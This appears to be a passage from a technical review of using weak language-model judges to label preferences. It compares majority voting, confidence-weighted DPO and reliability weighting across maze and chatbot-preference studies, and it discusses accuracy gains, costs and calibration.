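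One could distinguish these explanations by finding a task on which a frontier judge makes as many errors as Mixtral does in Lock. Both judges should gain about equally from repeated queries if only the ceiling matters, while Mixtral should gain more if the method fits small models better. Lin and colleagues propose something similar as future work, using more complex environments where more models would make similar ranking errors.

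Lin and colleagues' later study included a possible test case, Pistonball. GPT-4o did worse there than the two Llama models, so a frontier judge, unusually, had room to improve. But they asked GPT-4o only once per pair, and if it misunderstood how the pistons move the ball, it would probably make the same mistake on a second query.

They chose Mixtral because its rankings were the most inconsistent, so they expected it to improve most. That is sensible, but it creates another problem for the claim. It implies that the gain depends on a judge's inconsistency, which is not the same as its weakness. By that reasoning, Llama-3 8B should gain less than Mixtral, although it is the least accurate of the four judges.

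Their choice also means that the five-answer test included only the judge they expected to benefit most. A good result for Mixtral confirms that expectation but is weak evidence about small models in general. The chart that Lin and colleagues cite for Mixtral's larger benefit doesn't help either, because it shows the robot tasks with one answer per pair, including the poor result in Hopper. They probably meant to cite the chart of the five-answer test.

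### What a majority of five would add

Without measurements, the binomial formula for majority votes gives a rough idea of how the gain should vary with accuracy. The table uses it to show the gain from taking the majority of five independent answers instead of a single answer.

| Accuracy of one answer | Majority of five | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (Llama-3 8B in Lock) | 57.5% | 3.5 | 8% |
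| 60% | 68.3% | 8.3 | 21% |
| 65% (Mixtral in Lock) | 76.5% | 11.5 | 33% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 13.7 | 46% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 14.2 | 71% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 9.1 | 91% |
| 98% (GPT-4 in Lock) | 99.99% | 2.0 | over 99% |

Judges of middling accuracy gain the most points. If q is the accuracy of one answer, the accuracy of a five-vote majority rises with a slope of 30·q²·(1 − q)². The gain peaks where this slope falls to 1, at about 76% accuracy. Above the peak, few errors are left to remove, and below it the right answer's lead is too small for five votes to reveal it reliably. In Lock, Llama-3 70B would gain 9.9 points at 89% accuracy, so Mixtral would gain the most of the four judges and Llama-3 8B less than a third as much as Mixtral. Mixtral would also gain the most in NoLock, where its accuracy is 76%.

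The judges rank differently in the last column, which gives the gain as the share of errors removed. That share rises steadily with accuracy, and GPT-4 benefits most. Which judge gains most therefore depends on the unit, even in this simple model.

These calculated gains are in label accuracy, and nobody has measured the corresponding gains in policies. The policy gains could be quite different, because training seems to fail below some level of accuracy and succeed above it. A few extra answers could let a judge just below that level train a good policy where it previously trained no working one. Llama-3 70B would gain almost as many points of accuracy in Lock as Mixtral, but its single answers already train a good policy.

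The simulated judges in MultiLock are consistent with this. Ten answers per pair took the judge with 60% accuracy from failure to nearly the best return, and no other judge could have gained much more. This is the best support for Lin and colleagues' claim, but it depends on errors being independent. The simulation also included no judge below 60%, and the real Llama-3 8B was a few points below that in both mazes with locked doors.

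A few points of accuracy matter more when the judge is close to guessing, because the number of answers that a majority needs grows with 1/(q − ½)², where q is the judge's accuracy. A judge at 60% is ten points above guessing and a judge at 54% is only four, so the weaker judge needs about (10/4)², or roughly six, times as many answers. To match a majority of nine answers at 60%, it needs about 60 answers per pair, or 210,000 for the 3,500 pairs in Lock.

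At that point the weak judge may no longer be the cheaper option. GPT-4o costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so 60 answers from GPT-4o-mini would cost three times as much as one from GPT-4o. Replacing a judge that is close to guessing is therefore likely to be a better use of the money than asking it repeatedly, even in the favourable case where its errors are independent.

### Confidence weighting in language-model training

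A different research group provides a check with experiments on training language models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) presents a three-step method that uses very small judges to label pairs of written answers and gives less weight to labels the judge is unsure about.

- **Train the judge.** The judge is OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 125 million and 500 million parameters. They replace its last layer with one that gives each answer a single score. They then train it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 30% of a dataset of human preferences.
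- **Label the rest.** The judge scores both answers in each remaining pair, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The difference between the scores determines the weight of the label.
- **Train the larger model.** They use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which works without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, measured against a copy of the model from before this training. They multiply each pair's loss by its weight.

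The judge answers only once, so its confidence comes from the score difference instead of repeated queries. If c = sigmoid(score difference) is the probability that the judge assigns to its preferred answer, then

weight = 2·c − 1

If the judge rates both members of a pair equally, c = 0.5 and the pair gets a weight of 0. The weight is 0.4 at c = 0.7 and 0.98 at c = 0.99.

This resembles the confidence-weighted loss of Lin and colleagues but has a different end point. Let d be the trained model's lead for the preferred answer, which plays the same role as the difference between two states' scores. The two losses push d upwards with these strengths:

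- Lin and colleagues: c − sigmoid(d)
- Afzali and colleagues: (2·c − 1) · (1 − sigmoid(d))

At d = 0 both pushes equal c − ½, so training starts the same way. With c = 0.7, the first push reaches zero at d = 0.85, where the second is still 0.12. The second never reaches zero. Under the second weighting, an uncertain label has less influence than a confident one when the two conflict, but on its own it would eventually push the answers just as far apart. Using this weighting in a maze would slow the learning of doubtful score differences without keeping them small.

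### Small judges against human labels

Afzali and colleagues measure success by *gold reward accuracy*, which is how often a separate, pretrained reward model scores the trained model's answer above the answer the same model gave before preference training. A score of 50% means preference training produced no improvement by this measure.

In their main experiments, Afzali and colleagues tested confidence weighting on three datasets, with two large models and three variants of preference training. It averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for human labels on the same pairs and 65.7% for an earlier method by Tao and Li, which also uses weak judges but no weights. Afzali and colleagues describe these gains as about 5%, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute difference is a little over three percentage points.

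The comparison with Tao and Li's method doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because that method also trains its judges differently. Its judges agreed with the human labels on only 52 to 57% of pairs, compared with 63 to 69% for those of Afzali and colleagues. A cleaner comparison keeps the judge the same and changes only how training uses its labels. The table gives the gold reward accuracy for three ways of using the labels, on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of a dataset of conversations.

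| Judge and trained model | Data | Judge's agreement with humans | All labels, equal weights | Most confident 30% only | All labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 69.1% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 64.2% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B | Both | 63.8% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.3% | 66.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
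| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 63.1% | 52.3% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 63.2% | 63.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Throwing away 70% of the labels improved the result in all six cases, so the judge's confidence is clearly informative. Weighting the labels did better still, though the form of the weight seems to matter. When Afzali and colleagues used c itself as the weight, which never falls below one half, the average for the Qwen models was 69.4% instead of 72.7%. This supports giving almost no influence to labels on which the judge is guessing.

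The results don't show that weaker judges gain more from weighting. The judge with the lowest agreement, about 63%, had the two largest gains, 18.5 and 12.0 points, but a judge with almost the same agreement had the smallest, 4.0 points. All six agreement figures lie within six points of each other, and the two halves of the table also differ in which model was trained. No frontier judge went through the same procedure. Larger judges from the same family would not have widened the range much, since agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% for the one with 7 billion.

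The exact sizes of the gains are also uncertain. Each result comes from a single training run, and one baseline differs between tables. OPT-1.3B trained with human labels on both parts of the data scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. Confidence weighting scores 69.9%, so whether it beats human labels depends on which figure is used. The gap between the two figures is larger than most of the gains from weighting.

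The human labels are an unreliable standard. Even without weights, models trained on the small judges' labels did slightly better on average than models trained on human labels, although the judges disagreed with the human labels on about a third of pairs. Perhaps the judges' labels were less noisy, or perhaps their preferences were closer to those of the reward model used for scoring. Either way, 64% agreement with human labels doesn't mean the same as 64% accuracy in a maze, where every pair has a correct ranking.

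The study also has a ceiling effect, in the trained model. On the combined conversation data, the advantage over human labels fell from 9.9 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 points for one with 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues note that a larger model starts from a better baseline, so training has less room to improve it. Lin and colleagues have the same difficulty with GPT-4.

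### Where the confidence comes from

The judges of Afzali and colleagues had an advantage over Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the judges used in the mazes, because they had been trained on about 21,000 human-labelled pairs from the dataset they then labelled. The Bradley–Terry loss used in that training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a judge's score differences are somewhat related to how often it is right. Lin and colleagues used general-purpose models with a single worked example in the prompt, and nothing in that procedure ties consistency to accuracy.

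Weighting handles pairs of equally good answers well. In one comparison, both answers read "You're welcome", and the judge gave its arbitrary preference a weight of 0.03. Similarly, a maze judge comparing two equally good states would ideally split its answers evenly.

This connection can weaken when the trained model moves away from the judge's training data. Afzali and colleagues also tried an *online* version, in which the larger model keeps writing new answers during training and the small judge labels them. It did substantially worse than online training with a dedicated reward model, and the confidence weights did not prevent this. In a maze, too, a judge's confidence on states sampled before training may poorly predict its errors on states the agent reaches later.

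### Reliability weights that changed nothing

Not every sign of reliability is worth using as a weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether a statistical model predicts preferences better when apparently reliable comparisons get more weight. It tried more than ten signs of reliability on six datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. These signs came from outside the comparison itself, such as the English proficiency or apparent fatigue of the person who made it, or how well a judge agreed with other judges.

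| Dataset | Comparisons | Best sign of reliability | Change in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3,300 | Agreement with other judges | +0.0002 |
| PRISM | 22,000 | English proficiency | +0.0001 |
| Arena, newer version | 98,000 | Language or fatigue | +0.0001 |
| OASST1 | 31,000 | Number of reviews or language | 0.0000 |
| Arena, original version | 40,000 | Consistency on repeated pairs | Harmful |
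| UltraFeedback | 75,000 | Agreement across rating criteria | Harmful |

For the first four datasets, Li used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. In all four, the change was well within the chosen limit of 0.005, which is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than failing to find one. Li describes the result as equivalent to zero on all six datasets, but Li's results table lists the weights as harmful on the last two.

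The null result is about predicting preferences, and Li did not train a language model or an agent with these weights. It also doesn't contradict Afzali and colleagues, because a judge's score difference depends on the particular pair of answers, while a rater's English proficiency is the same for every pair the rater sees. Even a fluent, well-rested person has to guess when two answers are almost equally good. The finding that weighting by consistency did harm is closer to the idea behind repeated queries, and it suggests that consistency can be the wrong thing to reward.

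Most of Li's paper is about combining many judges, and it contains a result that bears on how much a weak judge can contribute. Suppose that the judges' errors are independent and that their accuracies p are known. Li proves that the best way of combining their verdicts is wrong with a probability of at most

½ · exp(−ΣC), where C = −½ · ln(1 − (2·p − 1)²)

and the sum includes one C for every verdict. The same bound applies to repeated, independent answers from one judge that is equally accurate on every pair. C is 0.003 for an answer at 54% accuracy, 0.087 at 70% and 0.51 at 90%. By this measure, each extra answer from a judge near chance adds very little, which agrees with the calculation for majorities of five.

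The formula also gives the same C to a judge that is right 30% of the time as to one that is right 70% of the time. A researcher who knows that a judge is usually wrong can reverse its verdicts. Repeated queries can't reveal this, but testing the judge on pairs with known answers can. For the weakest judges, a small set of such pairs may therefore help more than any number of repeated queries.

Li's experiments suggest the same, although their numbers are hard to believe. After calibration on pairs with known answers, the full panel of judges usually predicted the right answer better than the most accurate judges alone. On JudgeBench, the full panel's average loss was 0.016, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Before calibration, the panel was right on only 74% of pairs. Calibration mainly rescales the panel's confidence and should not normally add so much accuracy.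 It could do so if nearly all the right answers had the same label in the data, because the calibration would then learn to predict that label.

Researchers could also check whether a judge's consistency predicts its accuracy before paying for repeated queries across a whole dataset. They could ask the judge five times about each of 200 pairs of maze states whose correct rankings are known, then compare the accuracy of its majority answers on unanimous and split pairs. If the majority is right much more often on the unanimous pairs, the judge's confidence is informative and weighting by it should help. If the two accuracies are similar, the extra answers don't measure the risk of error, whatever the size of the judge.
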